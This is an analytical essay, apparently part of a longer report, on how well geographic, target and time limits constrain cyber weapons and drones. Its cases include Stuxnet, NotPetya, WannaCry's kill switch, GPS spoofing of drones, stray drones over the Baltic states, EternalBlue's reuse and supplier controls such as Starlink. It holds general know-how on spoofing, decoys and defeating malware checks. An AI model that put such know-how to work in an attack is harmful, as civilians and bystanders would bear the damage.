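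Once inside a company, NotPetya spread with stolen passwords and a leaked American exploit. Much like Stuxnet, it mostly looked for computers on networks the infected machine could already reach. Those networks included the foreign offices of any multinational with a branch in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million, and the American drugmaker Merck lost several hundred million dollars. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The Russian state oil company Rosneft also reported an attack.

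The comparison between NotPetya and Stuxnet is the clearest evidence that a payload check is useful. Both programs spread beyond their intended area through networks that companies trusted. Stuxnet did nothing to most of the computers it reached, apart from taking up space and having to be removed, while NotPetya disabled most of the ones it reached. Even a crude check for Ukrainian settings could have spared many of the computers abroad, though NotPetya would still have harmed Ukrainian businesses and hospitals.

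### SolarWinds and Viasat: when the attackers choose

Some attackers have people decide which infected systems to exploit. In 2020, spies whom the American government linked to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed an infected update. In February 2021 the White House said that the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly 0.6% of those customers.

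In Raymond and colleagues' terms, this was mainly an active control, because the attackers decided which victims to pursue. It restricted the spying effectively, but each of the other customers still had a backdoor on its network and had to find out whether anyone had used it. The backdoor did not copy itself, so its reach depended on SolarWinds' customer list.

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers entered the network that the satellite company Viasat used to manage the modems of its KA-SAT customers. They sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory, which disconnected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe.

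The attack did not spread from one modem to the next, so it damaged only the modems that received the commands. But if the attackers meant to restrict it to Ukraine, they failed. They could precisely target one company's equipment, but that equipment served people in many countries.

### Cases from 2026

SentinelOne discovered fast16 in April 2026. According to SC Media's *Fast16 malware*, the sabotage program dates from 2005 and spread through file shares with weak passwords. This method suited an attack on a single facility, but computers outside the target can have weak passwords too.

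The limit on Fast16's effect was much tighter. The program altered only certain software, by changing that software's code in the computer's memory, according to Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026). At first, analysts could only narrow down which software it targeted. SentinelOne identified three candidates, according to Security Boulevard, including PKPM, an engineering package, and MOHID, which models the movement of water. By May, other analysts had found Fast16's density threshold. If the program applied this threshold correctly, accidental damage to ordinary engineering work is unlikely.

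Fast16 also had a limit that its developers probably did not intend. The driver that did the tampering does not run on Windows 7 or later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet*. As laboratories replaced their computers after 2009, fewer of their machines could run it. The effect was similar to an expiry date, but it did not protect laboratories that kept their old computers.

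The code shows what fast16 was built to do and is good evidence of a narrow design. But it contains almost no evidence of how the design performed, because it doesn't show how many computers fast16 reached or whether anyone relied on a false result.

TeamPCP's March 2026 wiper checked for Iranian settings. VPN Central's *CanisterWorm turns destructive as TeamPCP deploys Iran-focused Kubernetes wiper* lists the time zone "Asia/Tehran" as one of them. Few computers outside Iran would have this setting. But administrators often set servers to universal time wherever the servers are, so the check could miss many Iranian targets.

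The wiper's language check is looser, since a Persian speaker in Los Angeles may use the same setting as one in Tehran. The wiper could also damage more than the computer that passed the check, because it was written to erase the whole cluster, including any machines in another country.

*TeamPCP Deploys Iran-Targeted Wiper Through Kubernetes and ICP Canisters*, Particle.news' summary of other outlets' reporting, says that the destructive code was short-lived and that its damage is unconfirmed. If the wiper did little damage inside Iran, an absence of reported damage elsewhere would be weak evidence that the check meant to limit it to Iran worked.

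### Why limits on effect have held better

Designers can test a payload check before release. Symantec reasons that Stuxnet's developers needed a copy of the plant's control equipment to test their code. They could not, however, copy every network that a contractor's laptop might join.

Errors in the two kinds of limit also have different consequences. If a payload check wrongly accepts a computer, the payload damages that computer and perhaps the equipment attached to it. If a limit on spread fails to contain one copy, that copy can produce thousands more, each of which could cross another boundary.

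In *Malware is Called Malicious for a Reason* (2014), Cobb and Lee, who worked for the antivirus company ESET, argue against relying on either kind of limit. They draw on a list of objections that antivirus specialists compiled in 1994, which begins with lack of control over spread and includes the difficulty of fixing bugs after release. The target might change its software or hardware just before or after the attack, and they doubt that a program could recognise the change and shut itself down. They also point out that commercial software companies test their products extensively and still keep engineers ready for problems that nobody predicted.

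Their objection is strong for spread and for payloads that act unless a check stops them. It is weaker for a payload that acts only when it finds a match, because an unexpected change will usually keep it from acting. Iran did change the number of centrifuges in its cascades, the linked groups that enrich uranium, and Langner concludes that this would have made Stuxnet's earlier attack useless. The result would have been a false stop, without the program having to identify what had changed.

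Few known attacks test how well a payload's limits hold. The Morris worm had no payload to restrict, and NotPetya's payload had no meaningful target check. Gauss's encrypted payload may never have been decrypted. Stuxnet provides most of the evidence, but the number of computers it infected is a misleading measure of how well its target check worked, because a computer with no Siemens controller attached could not have damaged one even if the check had failed.

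By early October 2010, according to Schneier, Siemens had reported 14 infected control systems, many of them in Germany. Suppose all 14 tested the payload check and it made no mistakes. A check with a true error rate of 19% would still produce that record about one time in 20, so the evidence that the check was reliable comes mainly from reading the code.

### What secrecy hides

The record of known attacks may make limits on spread look worse than they are, because researchers are most likely to find programs that spread too far. Suppose attackers carry out 20 operations with tight limits on spread, and the program escapes in two of them. If researchers discover only those two, the limits will seem to have failed every time, although they held in the other 18.

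Stuxnet 0.5 had been in a malware-scanning service's collection since 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Langner thinks researchers might never have identified it without the later, more conspicuous version, which still contained parts of the earlier attack. Fast16 remained undocumented for about 21 years.

Secrecy can also make limits on effect look more reliable than they are. A company hit by mistake with a wiper will notice its blank screens. Stuxnet and fast16 imitated ordinary faults, such as worn-out centrifuges and disappointing calculations. If either had damaged a bystander's systems, the victim might have blamed a supplier or its own engineers, and nobody would have recorded that a limit had failed.

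People who know about an operation also choose what to disclose. Langner notes that a New York Times reporter found perhaps five to ten senior officials who were eager to talk about Stuxnet and how clever it was. Officials have less reason to talk about an operation that damaged the wrong plant. When analysts have a copy of the code, as they do for Stuxnet, they can check a claim of precision against it. But they can't tell from the code everything it did to the equipment it reached, and for operations that remain secret, outsiders have neither the code nor a list of victims.

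## Can an adversary trick or disable a limit?

An adversary can defeat a scope limit without touching the weapon, because the limit depends on a measurement and the adversary may control what is measured. Even if its software has no flaws, a geofence will let a drone cross a border if a false signal shifts the drone's calculated position 100 km from its real one.

An adversary may want the weapon to stop early, which protects the target, or to act outside its limits, for example by striking its owner's allies. The same action can have both effects. If a port's operators jam navigation signals to protect its oil tanks, they may send a drone into a neighbouring country, intentionally or not.

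If a limit depends on a signal, the effect of interference depends on the rule the designer chose:

| Rule | If the adversary blocks the signal | If the adversary forges the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the signal arrives | The agent keeps going | The agent stops |
| Continue only while the signal arrives | The agent stops | The agent keeps going |

Neither rule is safe against an adversary who can both block and forge signals. Blocking is usually much easier than forging because it requires only noise rather than a convincing imitation.

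### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach a receiver, so a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. Jamming leaves the receiver with no position, but software can detect this and switch to a fallback. Spoofing gives the receiver a wrong position that looks normal, so the fallback may never start.

A team led by Todd Humphreys at the University of Texas tested spoofing on a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the results. The drone, an unmodified civilian model about five feet long, was hovering about 60 feet up. From a hilltop 620 m away, the team transmitted signals that made its receiver register false movement, and the autopilot corrected by flying the opposite way. When the false movement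 was upwards, the drone dropped towards the ground.

The drone also had an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors, and it ignored satellite readings of its height. But its software still used satellite readings of vertical speed to estimate height, which was enough to make the estimate wrong. An extra sensor protects a drone only if the software treats a disagreement between sensors as a warning, and this software blended the readings together instead.

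The team briefly took control of a drone that used unencrypted civilian signals and was hovering at a known spot. Shepard and colleagues found that making a drone crash with such equipment is not difficult, but steering it precisely is hard, partly because the operator must constantly know its true position to within metres. They also judged a sophisticated spoofer to be orders of magnitude harder to build than a jammer.

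### The captured RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly undamaged American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. He said they then spoofed its navigation so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. According to the engineer, the drone's underside was damaged because the two sites' altitudes differed by a few metres.

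American officials blamed a malfunction. General Norton Schwartz, the head of the U.S. Air Force, said Iran had nothing to do with the loss but would not release the cause, according to SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn’t Down Captured Drone*. Shepard and colleagues call Iran's claims highly questionable because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. They add that some experts thought the drone might have fallen back on civilian signals when the military ones were jammed.

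The case is weak evidence that spoofing can capture a military drone, because the American account doesn't explain how the drone landed nearly intact and the Iranian one doesn't explain how anyone got past the encryption. The sequence the engineer described is still a real type of weakness. An enemy who jams the link can trigger the lost-link procedure whenever they choose, and if that procedure relies on satellite navigation, they can attack the navigation too.

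### Stray drones in Poland, the Baltic states and Romania

The field evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers many more drones, but it rarely establishes why a particular one strayed.

On 10 September 2025, 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Poland reopens border with Belarus after two-week closure* (2025). Michigan Public (2025) reported that Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no targets in Poland. The chief of Belarus's general staff blamed electronic warfare by both sides, according to European Pravda's *Belarus claims that it shot down some drones that veered off course* (2025). The Polish government and *Weaken, divide and deter* (2025), by the Warsaw think tank OSW, both treated the incursion as a provocation. Jamming was common enough to make the Belarusian explanation believable, whether or not it was true, so a state can pass off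 a deliberate intrusion as a navigation failure.

Most of the drones that entered Baltic airspace in the spring of 2026 were Ukrainian and were aimed at Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland. Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in the region that May, up from three at the start of 2025, and they could reach up to 450 km, according to C4ISRNET's *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026). Russia denies steering the drones. On 7 May two of the drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace and damaged four empty tanks at a fuel depot in Rēzekne, 40 km from the border. Nobody was hurt, but Latvia's defence minister resigned, according to Höller's *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (2026).

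Ukraine's statements about the cause differ. European Pravda's *Ukraine apologises for drones entering Baltic states’ airspace* (2026), published on 30 March, reports that a foreign ministry spokesman blamed Russian electronic warfare for "some cases". A day later, the foreign minister said intelligence confirmed deliberate Russian action in all of them, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia deliberately redirects drones toward Baltic states, Finland, Ukraine says*.

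There is good reason to think Russian interference pushed many of these drones off course, but much less reason to think Russia chose where they went. The White Sands team found it far easier to disrupt a drone's flight than to control it. A transmitter that broadcasts false positioning signals across a region could send drones into Latvia without anyone aiming them there.

Estonia has published the most useful count of stray drones. In Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), Defence Minister Martin Herem reported 39 entries on 12 days and six drones that fell on Estonian territory. He listed electronic interference, damage from Russian air defences and mistakes in setting routes as possible causes. Ukraine had sent thousands of drones at targets near Estonia in the same period. If it sent at least 2,000, the 39 entries amount to less than 2% of them.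 The share that went off course was probably higher, because the count leaves out drones that strayed elsewhere and Estonian radars detect objects below 100 m only intermittently.

Wreckage often doesn't show what caused an incident. Estonian prosecutors could not establish even the origin of the drone that hit a power station chimney at Auvere in March 2026, because the explosion had destroyed too much of it, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026). Herem still includes it in a list of Ukrainian drones. Herem also had no confirmed explanation for a drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia on 11 November. At least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace that night, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*.

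Which limit would have helped depends on the cause. A geofence that excluded Estonia could stop a drone whose crew had entered the wrong route, but not one whose receiver wrongly placed it over Russia.

Ukraine said in June 2026 that Russian electronic warfare had made it lose control of a naval drone, which then drifted towards Romania (Popescu, *Constanța drone explosion*, 2026). Romania sent Ukraine 14 questions about the incident (Romania Insider, *Romania expects Ukraine to explain June 5 naval drone incident*, 2026). The 1907 rule that unanchored mines must become harmless within an hour of leaving human control would suit a drifting boat full of explosives, but Russia could then disarm such boats by jamming them for long enough.

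Ukraine also diverts Russian drones. Its electronic warfare forced 50 of 110 drones off course in one December raid, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine uses electronic warfare to redirect Shahed drones*. This is an effective defence for the cities the drones would have hit, but a diverted drone's warhead is still live when it comes down elsewhere unless the drone disarms itself.

### Decoys and look-alikes

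An adversary can copy the features in a target fingerprint onto something worthless or hide them on something valuable. A cheap transmitter can fool a weapon like Harpy by imitating a radar, and a metal shape can fool a radar seeker by imitating a tank. A decoy usually does no harm beyond wasting the attacker's weapon, but one placed beside an apartment block puts the people inside at risk.

Decoys also fool people. In 2022 a senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that wooden copies of HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian crews had apparently picked these targets from drone video, so this is weak evidence about automatic recognition.

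Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a more direct test, in which eight U.S. Marines tried to approach a detection system that engineers had spent days training on Marines walking. All eight reached it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 m, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had only learned to detect people walking. The test was very small and the system is now old, but any fingerprint that software learns from examples could fail in the same way.

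Russia has also covered parked bombers with car tyres. An American military technology official said in 2024 that this makes it harder for software to match an aircraft with stored images. There is no public count of how many weapons the tyres have defeated, and makers of current seekers don't publish how often decoys attract their seekers.

The 2026 strike on Rēzekne may be a case of a target check accepting the wrong object. Two drones hit the same point at an oil depot. In European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026), Modris Kairišs, head of the Latvian armed forces' centre for unmanned systems, suggested that the drones had been searching for programmed targets and that the depot's tanks looked like ones in Russia. Latvia has not confirmed this. The drones could also have hit the same point because they had the same target and the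 same error in position, although it would then be a coincidence that they hit an oil depot.

If Kairišs is right, the target check worked as designed and made the outcome worse. It was meant for an area where any large oil tank was Russian. Once interference had moved the drones out of that area, a check that could not tell Russian tanks from Latvian ones would guide them to a friendly country's depot, when they might otherwise have crashed in a field. A target fingerprint is therefore often safe only while the geographic limit around it holds.

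### WannaCry and the unregistered domain

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded payment, began spreading on 12 May 2017 and infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Before doing anything else, each copy tried to contact a random-looking web address. If it got an answer, it exited. Nobody owned the address, so for several hours no copy got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address in the code and registered it for about $11 to track infections. New copies then began to shut down.

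There are three main explanations for the check:

- **A deliberate kill switch.** The authors may have wanted a way to stop a worm that spread too far. This fits what the check did, but they left the address for anyone to register.
- **A test for analysts.** Hutchins suspected that the check was meant to detect simulated networks, which often answer every request so that malware will reveal its behaviour. An answer from an address that does not exist would give such a network away. This explains why the authors never registered it. However, a careful programmer would have tried several random addresses, so that registering one had no effect.
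- **Unfinished work.** The check may have been left over from testing. WannaCry had other crude features, such as three fixed payment addresses, which made it hard to tell which victims had paid.

The best explanation is probably that the program was trying to detect whether analysts were running it, and that this test was badly written. Such a test explains why the address was unregistered, and the poor quality of the rest of the program explains why it used only one. The authors have never explained it, so it could still have been a deliberate off switch.

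Whatever its purpose, the check let a stranger stop WannaCry, because the worm accepted any answer from the address. This did not recover files the worm had already encrypted, and computers that could not reach the address directly remained at risk. Other people soon tried to take the address offline by flooding it with traffic, which would have let existing copies resume. New versions appeared within days. One used a different address, which another researcher registered, and another had no check.

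### How defenders imitate safe conditions

Defenders can also protect a computer by giving it a feature that the malware is built to avoid. During the NotPetya outbreak in June 2017, the researcher Amit Serper found that the malware stopped if a file with its own name was already in the Windows folder. It used this check to detect an earlier infection, so an empty file with that name protected the computer. Administrators had to put the file on each machine before the malware arrived, and most victims learned of it too late.

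Emotet, a program that criminals used to deliver other malware, stored a marker on each computer it infected. In 2020 James Quinn of the security company Binary Defense found that a malformed marker made Emotet crash during installation. Defenders quietly used this to protect computers for about six months, until the criminals changed the code in an ordinary update.

Language checks like the one in LockBit 2.0 may last longer because they apparently keep the attackers out of trouble with the local police. Krebs on Security suggested in 2021 that users in other countries add a Russian keyboard to trigger the check. Criminals who remove the check to get around this risk infecting victims at home. The trick takes almost no effort, but it fails against malware that reads a different language setting or none at all.

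Programs such as Conficker stop when they detect a virtual machine like those analysts use, so some defenders make ordinary computers look like virtual machines. Attackers have less reason to keep this check as more companies run their normal work on virtual machines.

These methods all exploit a rule that stops the payload from acting on machines with a certain feature. If a payload instead acts only on machines that match a fingerprint, a defender who knows the fingerprint can change the matching feature, for example by renaming a computer. Environmental keying makes this harder by hiding the fingerprint.

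### What the remedies cost and what they leave open

Humphreys told Congress in 2012 that civilian GPS spoofing had no quick, easy and cheap fix and that even the best defences were not foolproof, according to *Taking It to the House*. That is still broadly true, although some of the defences he wanted now exist.

**Authenticated signals.** A digital signature lets a receiver check that navigation data came from a real satellite. Europe's Galileo system has offered this to civilian users since July 2025, and military GPS signals are encrypted. Users need compatible receivers, and checking takes time. The civilian GPS proposals that Shepard and colleagues reviewed left five minutes between checks of each satellite's signal, long enough for a weapon flying at 50 m/s to travel 15 km. Staggering the checks across ten satellites would cut the average gap to 30 seconds, or 1.5 km. Signatures don't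 stop jamming, and an adversary may still be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late to produce a false position.

Orders to stop can carry signatures too. The signature keeps an enemy from forging an order, but not from blocking one. Authentication also keeps control with whoever holds the key, which can be bad for bystanders. If WannaCry had required a signed answer from the domain it checked, Hutchins could not have stopped it by registering that domain.

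According to C4ISRNET, newer Ukrainian long-range drones carry antennas that filter out spoofing signals. These antennas combine several elements to reduce reception from the direction of a hostile transmitter. They add cost and weight, and each can suppress signals from only a limited number of directions at once, so they work less well where there are many transmitters.

**Independent sensors.** An inertial system doesn't use radio signals, so a false satellite signal can't affect it. A weapon can therefore compare its inertial and satellite positions and raise an alarm when they differ by more than drift could explain. At the drift rate used earlier, the allowed difference reaches 926 m after 30 minutes, and a false signal that stays within it causes no alarm. In the worst case, the inertial position is off by 926 m and the satellite position is another 926 m away in the same direction,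 which puts the satellite position 1,852 m from the true one.

This check limits how far a spoofer can move the weapon without detection, and the designer can add that distance to the geofence's margin. The check fails if satellite fixes continually correct the inertial position, because a false signal would then shift both positions together. With consumer-grade sensors, the allowance for drift becomes, within minutes, too large to be useful.

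Cameras that match the ground with stored images don't drift in this way, but they work poorly over water and in cloud, and snow can change how the ground looks. Two sensors also offer less protection than they seem to if one cause can disable both. If the designer makes the weapon abort when its sensors disagree, an adversary can end the mission with even a clumsy false signal.

**Internal clocks.** A satellite receiver gets both its time and its position from the signal, so a false signal could also make a weapon expire too early or too late. An inexpensive internal clock avoids this if the crew sets it before launch and no outside signal can adjust it. The remaining risks are that the crew sets it wrongly or that someone with physical access tampers with it. Malware has no equivalent protection, since whoever controls the infected computer usually controls its clock.

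Some limits, such as a weapon's fuel supply or its single warhead, need no outside signal, so an adversary cannot extend them with a transmitter. These limits are robust but imprecise. A drone with enough fuel to fly from northern Ukraine to the Russian port of Ust-Luga can also reach most of the Baltic states.

A designer could reduce the danger by letting the warhead arm only during a set period after launch. A drone flying 900 km at 50 m/s should arrive after five hours. A steady headwind of 10 m/s would delay it to six and a quarter hours, so the period has to last well over an hour or the drone will often arrive unable to explode. For most of the journey, a jammed or spoofed drone would crash without its warhead exploding. The protection is weakest near the target, and Ust-Luga is only a few dozen kilometres from Estonia. A drone that went astray there would already be armed and could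 cross the border within minutes.

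## Do limits survive when others capture or copy the weapon?

Unlike a shell, which destroys itself when it works, a cyber weapon delivers a copy of itself to the target. Whoever finds that copy can study it, duplicate it for almost nothing and reuse part of it. The most reusable part is usually the exploit, the code that uses a software flaw to get in. Most of the limits that have worked in cyber weapons restrict the payload, so someone who keeps the exploit and writes a new payload discards those limits without having to defeat them.

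In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft of American hacking tools to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. The comparison understates the problem because a thief can use a copied exploit any number of times, while stolen missiles run out. A navy would also notice that its missiles were missing, but the owner of a copied exploit still has the original and may not know that anyone else has it.

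### The proliferation argument

Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin, three American specialists in computer security and policy, argue that a state should consider later reuse by others when it judges how much harm a cyber weapon may do. Even a precisely targeted attack can hurt bystanders if it gives someone else the means to carry out a careless attack.

Sometimes others copy only the idea behind an attack. Few people believed that USB sticks could carry an attack into an isolated network until Stuxnet did it. Other programmers may also imitate a weapon's techniques in new code, or take the original code apart and use it. Payloads that a state hides in an enemy's network before a war add a further risk, because the enemy may find them intact, probably without the state knowing.

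Bellovin and colleagues distinguish reuse immediately after an attack from reuse in the longer term, perhaps days or weeks later. To prevent immediate reuse, the attacker can hide the code. For example, a small program can break in, download the payload and delete itself, so that defenders who later find the payload do not find the exploit. The attacker can also use environmental keying, which takes the decryption key from the target's computer.

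Delayed reuse is harder to prevent because prevention depends on what potential victims do. The proposed remedy is for the attacker to disclose the flaw once the weapon has served its purpose, so that the software's maker can fix it. The attacker then loses an exploit that might have worked again. Disclosure can also help criminals, who study each new patch to find the flaw and then attack computers that lack the patch. A state could instead warn only its friends, which would keep the exploit usable but leave everyone else exposed.

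### Aitel's objections

In July 2016 Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist who ran a security company, criticised an early version of this argument in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*. He objected most strongly to the argument's definition of a cyber weapon, which covers tools that steal data as well as tools that cause damage. States spy on each other constantly, and a rule meant for sabotage could cover all of that spying.

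Lin, in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, gives a reason for grouping spying and sabotage together. Only the payload determines which of the two an intrusion is, and a victim who discovers an intrusion usually can't tell. Aitel's distinction between them matters for rules about what a payload may do, since copying a file differs from wrecking a centrifuge. It matters much less for reuse, because the same exploit can deliver either payload.

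Aitel also called the reuse of captured weapons "not a real risk". Nobody had turned Stuxnet's code into another Stuxnet, and Aitel saw no consequences from the publication of source code from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team. Aitel asked why proliferation should worry anyone if a targeted weapon needs so much skill and intelligence about its target.

This is a good argument about payloads. Stuxnet's payload was useless against anything that did not resemble the plant at Natanz. But a Windows exploit works on millions of computers, and a criminal who doesn't care which ones it hits needs no intelligence about them. The Hacking Team example was also weak at the time, because criminals had started using exploits from that leak within days of it, in July 2015.

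Aitel's last objection was that publishing a flaw often leaves as many computers vulnerable as before, and that treating published research as proliferation would invite export controls that harm defenders. Less than four weeks after his post, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to release hacking tools from the NSA, which tested the claims about reuse and disclosure.

### EternalBlue

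EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in the Windows service that shares files between computers. Schneier writes in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that the American government, most likely the NSA, found the flaw before 2014.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers first appear and offer to auction stolen tools |
| 8 January 2017 | They publish a list of files that shows they have the "Eternal" exploits |
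| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry begins to spread |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya begins to spread |

When the NSA used EternalBlue, the main limit was outside the code. An operator chose a computer and gave the tool its address. WannaCry chose its targets automatically. According to Microsoft, each infected computer attacked others on its local network and also tried random addresses across the internet. It skipped addresses that began with 127 or with any number from 224 upwards, but ordinary public computers don't use those, so WannaCry had no geographic limit. The exploit worked only on unpatched copies of Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 and older versions, but that was a technical restriction, not a deliberate one.

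Without the leaked EternalBlue exploit, WannaCry would have been ordinary ransomware that had to reach each victim some other way, such as by email. The leak explains less of NotPetya's damage, because NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, which let it reach patched computers. State hackers in North Korea, Russia and China later used EternalBlue too, according to Task & Purpose.

The case refutes Aitel's claim about reuse but partly supports the one about disclosure. The patch came out 59 days before WannaCry, and many organisations still had not installed it, but computers that had it were safe from the exploit. The Washington Post reported that the NSA warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. A warning in 2014 would have given users three years to install the patch, though some old machines would have remained vulnerable.

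American officials have said that the government discloses most of the flaws it finds, and Schneier reports that the NSA's director put the share at 91%. That figure doesn't reflect how dangerous each flaw is. An agency has the most reason to keep the flaws that work best, and WannaCry needed only one of those.

### Copies made before the leak

At least two Chinese groups had copied American tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes an espionage group that used a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA backdoor, against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. An hour later, the group attacked a school or university in Belgium. These attacks came more than a year before DoublePulsar became public and nearly four months before Aitel dismissed the risk.

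Symantec suggested that Buckeye had rebuilt the tools from recorded network traffic. In *UPSynergy*, Lechtik and Grossman (2019) found good evidence for this in the exploit that delivered the backdoor. Its code contained unused fragments of other messages and fixed values for numbers that computers normally generate anew for each connection, as if someone had copied them from a recording. Buckeye had also found a second flaw to make the exploit work on newer versions of Windows. It would not have needed that flaw if it had possessed the NSA's upgraded exploit.

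If that explanation is right, a program that deletes itself after breaking in would not have prevented the copying. The exploit has to cross the network in a form the target's computer will process, so a defender who records the traffic can keep a copy.

The other group, APT31, copied the actual files. Itkin and Cohen (2021), in *The Story of Jian*, traced one of the group's exploits to an American original from 2013 that gives an intruder full control of a Windows computer they have already entered. APT31 made its version in 2014. The defence company Lockheed Martin later caught the copy and reported it to Microsoft. This suggests that APT31 had used it against an American target.

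The copiers did not fully understand what they had copied. They kept code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw, and added a debugging message that names the wrong type of error. A scope limit in copied code might survive the same way, because the new owner is afraid of breaking something, but probably only until it prevented the new owner from doing something they wanted to do.

### An iPhone exploit kit with three users

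In a more recent case, a new user kept the check on the target's device but not the limit on location. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three users in 2025. The first was a customer of a surveillance company. The second, a suspected Russian espionage group, hid the kit on Ukrainian websites and delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one location. The third, a criminal group operating from China, put the kit on fake financial websites and delivered it, with a payload that stole cryptocurrency, to visitors with vulnerable iPhones in any location.

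The kit also stops if the phone is in Lockdown Mode, Apple's high-security setting, or if the user is browsing privately. Those checks were still there when Google recovered the whole kit from the criminals. They may help the kit avoid detection, which would make them useful to every owner. The restriction on location would only have reduced the number of victims the criminals could reach.

The security company iVerify estimated that the Coruna kit had affected at least 42,000 devices, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026). iVerify also had some evidence that the kit began as an American government tool. Two former employees of the American contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that its Trenchant division had built at least part of the kit, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. Separately, a former Trenchant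 executive was sentenced to more than seven years in prison for selling eight exploits to a Russian broker, according to CyberScoop. Google could not establish how Coruna changed hands.

### What environmental keying protects

Environmental keying can protect a payload even after capture. The encrypted part of Gauss has stayed unreadable since 2012. But Kaspersky could read the code around it, including the full procedure for testing a computer and deriving the key. It also found that Gauss's USB files ran by exploiting a Windows shortcut flaw that Stuxnet had used. Someone with the same files could have kept the exploit and attached a different payload.

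Keying therefore prevents others from reusing the attacker's most specialised code, which few of them could have used anyway. The access code, which is useful to everyone, remains exposed because it has to stay unencrypted.

Other ways of obscuring code only delay an analyst. XLoader, a data-stealing program, has many layers of encryption, but the keys are hidden inside it. Bukhteyev (2025) found that generative AI cut the time needed to analyse it from days to hours. Generative AI can't extract a key that isn't in the program, though it might help an analyst guess it.

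### Captured drones

Capturing a drone gives the new owner only one weapon, but that weapon may be easy to adapt. Many small attack drones in Ukraine use commercial flight controllers and freely available software, and both armies repair and reuse enemy drones that come down intact. Anyone who reprograms the controller can erase a stored geofence. The battery still limits the drone's range, but within that range the new owner can use the drone against the side that lost it.

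Forbes reported in April 2025 that some Ukrainian drones carried malware to prevent their reuse after capture. According to a video from the Russian side, the malware could burn out a USB port, block reprogramming, or let Ukrainians take over a reused drone and locate its new operator. One video is weak evidence of how common or effective these measures are. A Russian technician could avoid the malware by replacing the cheap flight controller and keeping the motors and frame. Ukrainian technicians must also be able to repair their own drones without triggering the malware.

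An enemy can also copy the design. Israel said that an Iranian drone it shot down in February 2018 was modelled on the American RQ-170 that Iran had captured in 2011. Builders who copy an airframe don't have to copy its software, so they decide what limits the new drone will have.

### Limits that a supplier imposes

Suppliers also try to restrict weapons they hand over willingly. A promise is the weakest restriction. iVerify, quoted by PC Gamer, warned that spyware makers and their government customers promise limited use, but that control is lost once the tool is sold. A supplier can instead build the restriction into the weapon or keep control of something the weapon needs.

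In December 2022, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had secretly altered the HIMARS rocket launchers the United States sent to Ukraine that year so that they could not fire long-range missiles such as ATACMS, some versions of which can reach about 300 km. Washington wanted to reduce the risk of strikes deep inside Russia. It also declined to supply the missiles, and the rockets it did send could reach about 80 km.

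This limit restricted distance, which is only a proxy for where a rocket lands. A launcher 10 km from the border could still have hit targets up to 70 km inside Russia, and Ukraine's assurances were the only safeguard against this. The case also provides little evidence of how hard the alteration was to remove, because Ukraine had no ATACMS to fire until the United States supplied some. Ukraine first used them in October 2023, so the Americans must by then have reversed the change or provided a launcher without it.

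A recipient who has the launcher can try to modify it, but this won't work with Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine uses for communications and to control some drones, because a terminal is useless unless SpaceX's network accepts it. In September 2022, Ukrainian naval drones on their way to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea lost their connection. The limit held, but the operators apparently did not know where it was until their drones reached it. According to Walter Isaacson's corrected account, coverage near Crimea was already off, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. Isaacson's biography of Musk originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch it off.

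A geographic limit also applies regardless of who is using a terminal. Russian troops obtained Starlink terminals through intermediaries and used them near the front, where switching off an area would have cut off Ukrainian units too. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry began to require registration, and unregistered terminals in Ukraine stopped working. Registration is a better indication of who is using a terminal than location is, but it still identifies only the terminal. A Russian unit could capture a registered one or pay someone in Ukraine to register another.

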